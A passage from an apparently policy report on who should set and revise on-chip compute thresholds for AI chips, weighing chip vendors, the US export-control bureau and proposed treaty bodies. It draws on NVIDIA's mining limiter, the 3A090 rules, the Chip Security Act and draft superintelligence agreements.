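NVIDIA later restored the limit and extended it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reports that these carried a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards people had already bought kept their full speed. In October 2022 another driver lifted the restriction. *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports PC Gamer's test of an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed on a cryptocurrency closely related to Ethereum rose from 75 million hashes a second to more than 103 million. By then Ethereum no longer used mining, and PC Gamer considered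 even the higher speed far from profitable.

NVIDIA had therefore introduced a threshold, widened its scope and dropped it in 20 months, and it dropped it only after the original purpose had gone. That counts in vendors' favour. But the public learned of the accidental removal from two hardware news sites, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* credits a Reddit user with the news of the deliberate one. Anybody with a gaming card could test whether the limit was still in place. Far fewer people have access to large AI clusters, and an owner whose chips had lost their limit without an announcement would have little reason to mention it, so a regulator would have to test chips itself.

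The comparison is imperfect because a failure of the mining limiter left gamers with fewer graphics cards, whereas states would be relying on an AI threshold for their security. The engineering also differs. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. A cap on training that didn't restrict ordinary use of models would have to distinguish them, and would be closer to what NVIDIA attempted in 2021.

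### Sales, governments and the lack of a mandate

A vendor that set the thresholds would affect the value of its own products. In April 2025 the US government began to require export licences for two AI chips, NVIDIA's H20 and AMD's MI308. NVIDIA expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments, and AMD about $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). NVIDIA still sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its older Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding*. These figures concern rules about sales, but a strict run-time threshold would also make a chip less attractive to buyers.

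Vendors sometimes have a commercial reason to want a threshold. Petrie suggests that they might welcome offline licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. They would then want a threshold just strict enough to satisfy the government that controlled the exports. A vendor that set stricter limits than the government required would probably lose customers to rivals that didn't.

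Governments can also put pressure on a vendor. NVIDIA is an American company, so a foreign government that accepted its threshold would have to consider whether the US government had influenced the number or could order a change. China's internet regulator has already demanded documents about an alleged back door in the H20, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. NVIDIA denied that there was one, but outsiders would find that hard to check because NVIDIA writes and signs the firmware itself.

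American politicians also have doubts. A June 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website contains questions for NVIDIA about its compliance with export law and the accuracy of its public statements on chips diverted to China. The letter cites prosecutions over $160 million of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million of servers. At a committee hearing on 3 December, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If that explanation is right, it weakens the argument from vendors' knowledge, because whoever issues usage licences has to know who owns each chip as well as how it works.

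Vendors also have no public mandate, and two recent press reports suggest what private rule-making could look like. The *Financial Times* reported on 3 November 2026 that NVIDIA had told cloud providers to keep Chinese customers to at most 49% of their business on new contracts. NVIDIA staff apparently passed this on by word of mouth, and the company neither confirmed nor denied it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). No chip enforces this limit. But if the report is accurate, a vendor set a numerical limit with worldwide effect without publishing the rule or the reasons for it, so a cloud provider that wanted to contest the number would have no text to cite.

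The other report, from August 2026, concerned data centres whose income NVIDIA had partly guaranteed. NVIDIA had allegedly told some of their operators to lease its chips only to customers it approved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, some operators objected that they should choose their own customers, and people inside NVIDIA worried about competition law. NVIDIA denied pausing the programme. A vendor that decided how much computation each customer could use would probably meet the same objections, since some of those customers compete with each other and NVIDIA has financial ties to several.

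### Vendors as distributors

Petrie does not name the body that should decide on licences, but thinks it should "probably not" be the chip manufacturers, because of their potential conflict of interest. In Petrie's example, a manufacturer might approve a licence to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one.

Manufacturers could still deliver the licences. Chip owners would send the regulator, in the simplest case by email, their chips' identity numbers and any other information it wanted, such as the chips' location and purpose. The regulator would sign the licences and pass them to the manufacturer, which would send them out from its existing servers. The regulator would not have to run much technical infrastructure, and the manufacturer could not approve a licence by accident. The manufacturer also could not block a licence by refusing to deliver it, because a chip accepts the signed file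 however it arrives.

The same division of work would suit a signed file containing a threshold. This division guards against a vendor's mistakes and delays in handling licences, but not against a vendor that deliberately changes the firmware. To guard against that, the regulator would still need a key anchored in the hardware and a say over each firmware release.

### NVIDIA on kill switches

NVIDIA has publicly opposed one kind of control that such a system might involve. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would create a single point of failure and help hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages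 and in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber accepted optional software that users control, but compared a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber was writing about controls that work remotely, without the user's knowledge and consent. Offline licensing needs no remote connection, and owners would know about it when they bought the chip. Unlike the Clipper Chip, it would let a regulator stop a chip without seeing any of its data. The owner still could not switch the mechanism off, which is what Reber objected to in the parking-brake comparison.

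The warning about a single point of failure deserves more weight. Reber lists medical scanners and air-traffic systems among the equipment that uses NVIDIA chips, and licensed chips could stop working if the regulator's licensing office failed. Petrie says that anybody who obtained the regulator's secret key could produce valid licences. But the vendor's firmware key is already a single point of failure, since anyone who stole it could sign firmware that disabled chips or removed their limits. Requiring a second party's signature on firmware would reduce that danger but slow repairs.

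The mining limiter partly conflicts with this position. NVIDIA built the restriction into a product, and owners could not turn it off. But it was not a secret kill switch, because NVIDIA announced it and it slowed one activity without disabling the card.

### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced stricter checks on where its chips go. It will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as one very large training run might use. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

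Fleet Intelligence is an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. TRT World reported that, before the release, an NVIDIA official told reporters the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with the company's servers, since a quick reply cannot have travelled far.

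None of this is a threshold in the sense used here. The software only reads data, so it cannot block or slow a computation, and its stated purpose is to report a chip's identity and location, regardless of how much computation the chip does. But it shows that a vendor can change its terms without a new law. NVIDIA first presented the software as an optional update and now requires some customers to install it. It is unclear how binding this requirement is, because NVIDIA has given no starting date and has not disclosed penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

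The announcement also covered limits on sales. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says limits on the types and quantities of chips for export "will be adjusted over time", which could suggest that NVIDIA would adjust them. In its own statement, NVIDIA said it was confident that Congress, working with the administration, would set appropriate limits and "adapt those limits as technology advances".

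NVIDIA's tone has changed. When the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits on AI chips, the company called the rule misguided and praised earlier governments for not dictating how companies designed and marketed their products. It now accepts that elected politicians should decide which chips may go to "countries of concern" and how many. But a sales limit applies before the buyer receives the chip, so accepting one does not commit NVIDIA to building chips that enforce a government's threshold afterwards.

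## Could the exporting state set the thresholds?

A government that controls the supply of AI chips can attach conditions to their sale. The United States has done this since October 2022 through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Bureau publishes its thresholds and the reasons for them, and it has revised its rules several times, so American export controls provide the fullest record of a state choosing thresholds for AI chips.

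The numbers determine which chips a company needs an export licence to ship, and to which countries. An export licence is permission to send goods abroad, and is separate from the usage licences that chips check. The numbers no longer apply once a chip is delivered. The record is therefore good evidence of how a state picks and revises a threshold, but weaker evidence of whether foreign owners would accept a threshold that their chips kept enforcing after delivery.

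### The 2022 threshold and the chips that NVIDIA built to fit it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a category on the US control list called 3A090. A chip belonged to it only if it met two criteria:

- **Link speed.** The chip could exchange data with other chips, memory excluded, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- **Processing.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

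Multiplying by the bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The Bureau used the highest values the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

Companies needed an export licence to send such chips to China, and the Bureau would normally refuse it. Its stated reasons were that China was using advanced computing for military decision-making, surveillance, and the design of weapons, including nuclear ones.

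A chip had to meet both criteria to be controlled, so a manufacturer could escape the control by missing one. For China, NVIDIA made the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing speed but slower links to other chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher link speed, so NVIDIA had to slow the links in a way that buyers could not undo. A threshold that officials in Washington had chosen to regulate sales thus became a bandwidth limit inside chips in Chinese data centres.

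This is the closest a state has come to setting an on-chip threshold, but the Bureau set only the maximum, and NVIDIA decided how far below it to go. The Bureau also could not tighten the limit on chips already delivered. The limit still allowed a great deal of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips.

### The 2023 revision

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed criterion. The Bureau said it had learned that some chips outside the original category were nearly as useful for training AI models. The A800 and H800 still scored above 4,800 for processing, so NVIDIA now needed licences to sell them to China.

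The Bureau kept the figure of 4,800, renamed the score "total processing performance", and specified how to calculate it, because companies had complained that several methods were possible. It also added a second measure, performance density, which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said this measure was meant to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to achieve similar performance.

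Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and measures 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6. If the manufacturer divided the design into three smaller chips, each would score 1,600, but its density would still be 6. The new rule would cover all three, as the table shows.

| Processing score | Performance density | What a company needs to send a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | An export licence, which the Bureau normally refuses |
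| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | An export licence, which the Bureau normally refuses |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice, with 25 days for the Bureau to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice, with 25 days for the Bureau to object |

The Bureau exempted chips that scored below 4,800 if their makers had not designed or marketed them for data centres, so that the new lower limits would not gradually cover ordinary consumer products as those products improved. The exemption depends partly on how a company describes its product, and the Bureau asked for suggestions on a better definition.

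The Bureau also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to dozens of other countries, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on. This did not affect the A800s and H800s that NVIDIA had delivered in the meantime. The Bureau knew that delay created this kind of problem. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, it replied that a six-month wait in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. An updatable run-time threshold would reduce the problem, since it could also apply to stockpiled chips.

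### Later changes

In late 2024 the controls expanded again, to chips with advanced high-bandwidth memory, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide limits, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for China to fall below the 2023 thresholds, but the licence requirement of April 2025 covered it anyway.

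The next large change loosened the rules instead. JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Both chips still needed a licence, but officials would now consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy applies to chips exported from the United States to China and Macau that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

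The Bureau apparently fitted these numbers to the two products. The H200 scores 15,832 and the MI325X 20,800, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the hardware vendor Introl. The ceiling is only 1% above the MI325X's score, and more than four times the 4,800 at which control begins. The Bureau also seems to have learned from the A800. According to the rule's summary, a chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so NVIDIA cannot design a new chip to score just under the ceiling.

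To protect American buyers, an exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips before export, whereas in 2022 the Bureau relied on the manufacturer's brochure.

The latest change concerns American chips in other countries' data centres, which Chinese companies can rent and use over the internet. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The department said it wanted to stop buyers from using remote access to get around restrictions. The rule came days after Jensen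 Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive over a personal relationship that had raised security concerns. The company reinstated him soon afterwards, according to Moran's *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (2026).

The two main versions of 3A090 are a year apart. A cap on computation would need revising about that often if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, and more often if the higher estimates are right. But the Bureau acted when manufacturers found a way around a threshold, when the president changed his policy on sales to China, and when officials worried about rented chips, not to keep up with efficiency. None of these revisions followed a published formula or timetable.

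The purpose of the thresholds has also shifted. The January 2026 rule aims to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so the thresholds can rise as American chips improve. Thresholds meant to guard against a fixed danger would need to fall as training methods improve. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a Bureau press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", a principle that could justify moving a threshold either way.

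### Making exports conditional on an on-chip threshold

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau invited companies to propose chips that could be exempt from 3A090 because they had built-in limits. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but their connection to anything outside the group would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would recognise each other by cryptographic signatures, with the secret keys held in tamper-proof hardware. The Bureau also asked how much such products would cost, how long they would take to bring to market, and whether anybody would buy them. The 2024 RAND report that introduced the fixed set was a response to this request.

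A group of 256 chips is small for frontier training. At the H200 speed that Introl gives, 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 256 chips running at full speed would need about 12.5 years to perform 10^26 operations. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, then after two years the same group could reach a capability that once required 10^26 operations in about four months. A figure that the exporting state fixed at the time of sale would therefore become outdated, as any other regulator's would.

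CNAS therefore prefers adjustable limits. It describes a cap on fast networking with technical parameters "updateable by the exporter", so that policy can follow changes in AI development without being tied to one generation of hardware. In ordinary export law, the exporter is the company that ships the goods. If CNAS means the same, the state would set the policy but a vendor would send out the new limit, so the state would again depend on the vendor's signing key.

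CNAS also recommends that the Commerce Department publish a list of security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from any new export restrictions. Manufacturers would get a more predictable market. The state would give up some freedom to change its sales rules, but it could still change the threshold inside the chip if the listed features included an updatable threshold.

Much of the administration this would need already exists. The Bureau could write the required limit into its licence conditions, and the laboratories that check a chip's speed under the January 2026 rule could also check that the limit works. But an owner who attacks the hardware can defeat a limit that passed an ordinary test, which is why CNAS wants government funding for stronger security features.

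On-chip limits appeal to an exporting state mainly because they apply wherever the chip goes, even if it is smuggled. CNAS mentions a smuggler who set up a company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then sent the chips to China. Anyone can set up such a company within days for a few thousand dollars, while an investigation can take years.

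A threshold set by the exporting state works only if smugglers cannot get chips without it. If manufacturers put the limit only in an export version, smugglers would look for the version sold to American or allied customers. To prevent this, the state would have to require the mechanism in every advanced chip, including those for its own companies, and leave it inactive or set a higher threshold at home. The export control would then also regulate domestic hardware, and more people would oppose it.

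### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. The Senate version gave companies 180 days to comply, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A later text, which the House Rules Committee (2025) published as a proposed amendment that August, gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department would have to use technology that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law passed.

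The department would have some choice of method. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, allows on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips, and automatic checks in which a trusted server contacts the chip and times the reply. It also allows other mechanisms the Secretary of Commerce approves. Companies would have to report chips that ended up in the wrong place.

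The automatic checks would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that the firmware update would cost less than a million dollars and that the checks would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

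None of this would let the department set a run-time threshold. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch or geofencing (a feature that disables a chip outside a permitted area). A threshold that blocked or slowed a computation would hinder the chip. One that only reported a computation might not, but the bill's requirement concerns a chip's location, not how much work it does.

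The Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the quoted clause only prevents officials from using this Act to demand one. Congress could still require one through another law, and a manufacturer could add one voluntarily. The bill also leaves room for later additions. PolicyRisk's summary describes a phased programme of further protections, and the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 directs the Commerce Department to study additional safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

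The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by July its supporters expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill. The Senate's version included it by 11 November, but negotiations over the final text were continuing. The White House had discussed the bill with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

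In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Lawmakers who wanted to set a run-time threshold would depend even more on what the manufacturers know.

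### Foster's proposal for operating licences

Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Under the Chip Security Act, officials would only learn that somebody had diverted a chip, whereas licensing could keep the diverted chip from working.

This resembles offline licensing, but Foster has published no text that settles who would issue the licences, how long they would last, or whether they would limit the amount of computation or simply switch a chip on. Those choices determine how much power the state would have over thresholds. Officials would decide only once who may use a chip if its licence were permanent, but monthly licences with a limited computation allowance would let them revise the threshold twelve times a year without writing new firmware.

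A scheme that covered foreign owners would make their data centres dependent on regular approval from the US government. It would also have to decide how to treat chips in the United States. Foster's party will control the House of Representatives from January 2027, which gives the bill a better chance of a hearing, but the bill would still need the support of the Senate and the president.

### Speed and legal authority

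An exporting state's officials can act faster than its legislature because they already have the power to change export rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of controlled goods without first publishing a proposal or inviting comments. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. The Chip Security Act, by comparison, had been in Congress for 18 months by November 2026.

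Under the Bureau's foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad can also need a US export licence if its manufacture relied on certain American technology or software. Under the 2023 rule, foreign chip factories should be suspicious of an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory if the customer is in a restricted country or has its headquarters in one. Few other governments could set conditions for so large a share of the world's AI chips.

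The same law gives a weaker basis for controlling a chip after delivery. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers, and an owner who runs a large computation does none of these. According to CBS News, NVIDIA supports legislation that would give the November 2026 remote-access rules explicit legal authority. This suggests that the existing authority is open to dispute. The exporting state would have a stronger case if the buyer had accepted an updatable threshold as a condition of the original export licence.

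Acting quickly also has disadvantages. The 2022 rule contained ambiguous definitions that took a year to correct. For the 2023 revision, the Bureau considered 43 public comments on 78 topics and consulted its technical advisory committees about the numbers. It invited no comments on the January 2026 rule. A wrong threshold sent to working chips could stop computations in progress, which is more disruptive than the shipment delays caused by an error in a sales rule.

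Policy can also swing between and within administrations. In a little over three years, American officials went from normally refusing chips that scored 4,800 to considering ones that score almost 21,000. Congress may take back some of this power through the AI Overwatch Act, also in the Senate's defence bill, which would give it more oversight of advanced chip exports, according to The Korea Times. That would check the executive, but both branches answer to American voters.

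### What importing countries can do

An importing country has no vote on the thresholds. Foreign governments and companies may comment when the Bureau invites them to, but the Bureau does not have to invite comments, and its stated duty is to American security and foreign policy. This is true for allies and neutral countries as well as rivals. Brazil and Singapore, for example, became subject to new licence requirements in November 2026 because American officials were worried about China.

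The terms are also one-sided. An exporter's threshold limits only the buyers, so the exporter's own developers can still train larger models. The January 2026 rule explicitly cites the need to maintain American technological superiority as its background. A Chinese official would have good reason to suspect that the United States would set an on-chip threshold for the same purpose, even if the threshold was reasonable on safety grounds.

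Even a weaker measure, the American proposal for location tracking, appears to have fuelled the concerns behind China's questions to NVIDIA about back doors in 2025, according to Transformer. That proposal was not law, and tracking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. A threshold that the US government could lower after the sale would give China much better grounds for suspicion, because a foreign state could then control how well the chip worked.

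Some American critics share part of this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would open new ways to attack chips, including those that allied countries rely on. That would depend on the design, but a machine that accepts instructions from a foreign regulator has one more channel that its owner must defend and cannot close.

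An importer that distrusts the threshold can buy other chips or make its own. How attractive that is depends on how far American chips are ahead. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would reach seventeen times by 2027. He was quoted in March 2026 by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours the Chip Security Act. If he is right, the best American chip would still outperform Huawei's best unless an on-chip limit removed more than 80% of its performance, or 94% by 2027.

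But a threshold on training does not reduce a chip's value equally for every customer. A hospital that runs finished models might never notice it. A developer that wants to train a frontier model would lose the one use it was paying for, so even a much slower chip without the limit would be worth more to it. The customers the threshold is meant to restrain therefore have the strongest reason to switch to another supplier. The comparison of single chips also omits price, software and how many chips Huawei can produce. Transformer mentions reported efforts to triple China's production of AI chips in 2026.

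China's government can also refuse imports. In January 2026 it allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200 chips while it tried to balance the need for computing against the growth of domestic manufacturers, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Those chips had no on-chip threshold. A threshold would have given the government another argument for buying domestic chips.

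An exporting state therefore has the most influence while its chips are far ahead, but using that influence encourages others to catch up. CNAS already worries that broad controls lead foreign companies to remove American firms from their supply chains. A precise on-chip limit might reduce this effect by letting more customers buy chips freely. It might instead increase it, because those customers would have to keep trusting Washington after the sale.

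The Bureau treated its first AI chip threshold as provisional. In the 2022 rule, it described the control as unilateral and promised that, if an international export control group adopted controls on the same technology, the Bureau would replace its own with the group's.

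## Could a treaty body set the thresholds?

The main objection to letting the exporting state set a threshold is that the other countries bound by it have no vote. An international body could give them one. States would agree on the first threshold in a treaty and give a treaty body the power to change it. No such body exists for AI, so the evidence comes from proposals and from older treaties whose members had to keep technical limits up to date.

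The proposals differ even on whether to ban training above the threshold or only supervise it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, recommends a treaty requiring rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold.

### An expert panel

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above a threshold. For chips with a built-in FLOP cap, an international or multilateral body would set the cap, certify the hardware designs and oversee firmware updates. Giving one body all three jobs makes sense, because whoever controls the firmware can change the cap anyway. For offline licensing, the paper leaves open whether a national regulator or a treaty body would set the allowance.

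They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold. They also want regulators to be able to act quickly, and point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's FLOP threshold without a full parliamentary vote. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. But EU members had already given some of their law-making power to common institutions, while the members of a new treaty body would first have to agree to give it that power.

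Al Ramiah and colleagues' discussion of thresholds and FLOP caps gives no voting rule and leaves unclear whether the panel would decide or only advise. The only trigger they describe for a revision is a model matching an earlier level of performance with less computation than the previous best, which would lower the threshold. They do not discuss raising it. Their figure of 10^25 FLOP is an example taken from existing regulatory proposals, in which crossing it leads to closer scrutiny. However, a later comparison by Barten and Koopmanschap, who also co-wrote the paper with Al Ramiah, lists 10^25 FLOP as the strict limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal.

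### Two governments with a veto each

The research institute MIRI has written out the rules in much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft agreement. Its two main organs would be a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, and an Executive Council that supervises it. The council would at first have only two members, the United States and China.

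The Technical Body proposes changes to the thresholds, and either Council member can veto them. The Council's own decisions need consensus, and without it the existing rules stay. Other countries could join the agreement and might be invited to the Council's debates, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent.

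If waiting for the normal process would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a FLOP threshold, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. The clause covers increases as well as reductions, though a delay in raising a threshold seems unlikely to create a security risk. It doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue the same change after it lapses.

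The agreement starts from these numbers, which Scher and colleagues describe as guesses that need further study:

- **10^24 FLOP.** Training runs above this are prohibited.
- **10^23 FLOP.** This is the limit on further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.
- **10^22 FLOP.** Runs above this need approval in advance and are monitored.
- **16 H100-equivalents.** Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

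The upper limit is a little below the 3×10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which leaves some margin for better training methods. The limit on further training is lower because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so it is too late to stop people from using those models. A treaty could still stop large modifications.

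These numbers depend on each other. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. If the Council lowered the ban's threshold to 10^23 without changing the cluster size, an unmonitored cluster could exceed it in a little over ten weeks. The emergency power therefore needs to cover both the ban's threshold and the cluster size.

American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so each government has a veto over individual models as well as over the threshold. The Technical Body can also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, without changing the general threshold. Either government can veto these exceptions too.

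At first, inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips would enforce these rules, so a new threshold would require new instructions to them but no firmware update. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms so that owners could use their chips more freely with fewer inspections.

### Fifteen members and no veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP thresholds and cluster size but very different voting rules. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats, and the other ten seats would go to countries elected from different regions for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

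The agency's Director-General proposes new thresholds and has the same power to make emergency changes for 30 days. The Council then tries to reach consensus. If it can't do so within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Two-thirds of the Council must attend, so with ten members present, six could change the threshold even if both the United States and China objected.

An exemption allowing a medical project to exceed 10^24 FLOP takes a two-thirds majority, while raising the limit for everybody takes only a simple majority. Negotiators would probably want to reverse these requirements, or at least make it harder to raise the general threshold than to lower it.

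The draft also lets the agency restrict the bandwidth between chips, their FLOP rate and their numerical precision, so that inspectors can tell permitted work from prohibited training. These are the limits a chip could most easily enforce itself, but the draft gives no starting values for them.

The two texts differ mainly on what should happen when a major power objects. A veto makes the agreement easier to join but leaves the old threshold in force whenever the United States and China disagree. That favours whichever side wants more capable AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a year of deadlock weakens the limit on that capability as much as raising the threshold sixfold would. Both texts restrict research into more efficient training to slow this weakening. Majority voting avoids the deadlock, but outvoting the United States or China would achieve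 little if that country then stopped complying.

### Starting numbers a thousandfold apart

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, starts with far higher thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP and clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. It requires a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and for clusters faster than 10^17 operations per second. The comparison covers technical mechanisms, not institutions, so it does not record who could change these thresholds or by what vote.

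The highest permitted cluster speed is roughly that of 10,000 H100s. Such a cluster would take just over three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit helps enforce the limit on total computation, much as the 16-H100 limit does in MIRI's agreement.

The two bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP nearly four years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP today. The first threshold that negotiators choose could therefore matter more than several years of later revisions.

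The lower number is also much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide it, mainly because satellites can see its large cooling equipment. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features. A falling cap could therefore become unenforceable well before it covered the single graphics card in Barnett's example. The estimate comes from one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

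### Why scope thresholds need continual renegotiation

In their study of flexHEG, a proposed secure processor beside each AI chip, Aarne and Petrie would have an international body set a different group of thresholds. It would decide which chips count as relevant to AI, which of those must carry flexHEG, and how large a cluster of chips without it may be. They give no starting values because the right ones depend on the agreement's aims and the technology available at the time.

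Aarne and Petrie expect these limits to move in both directions. The body might tighten them if inspectors struggled to oversee ordinary clusters, or if models trained on such clusters turned out to be more dangerous than expected. It might loosen them if oversight worked well or a feared capability proved manageable. Member states would need to reach "some form of consensus", but Aarne and Petrie do not specify which organ would propose changes or what majority would be needed to adopt them.

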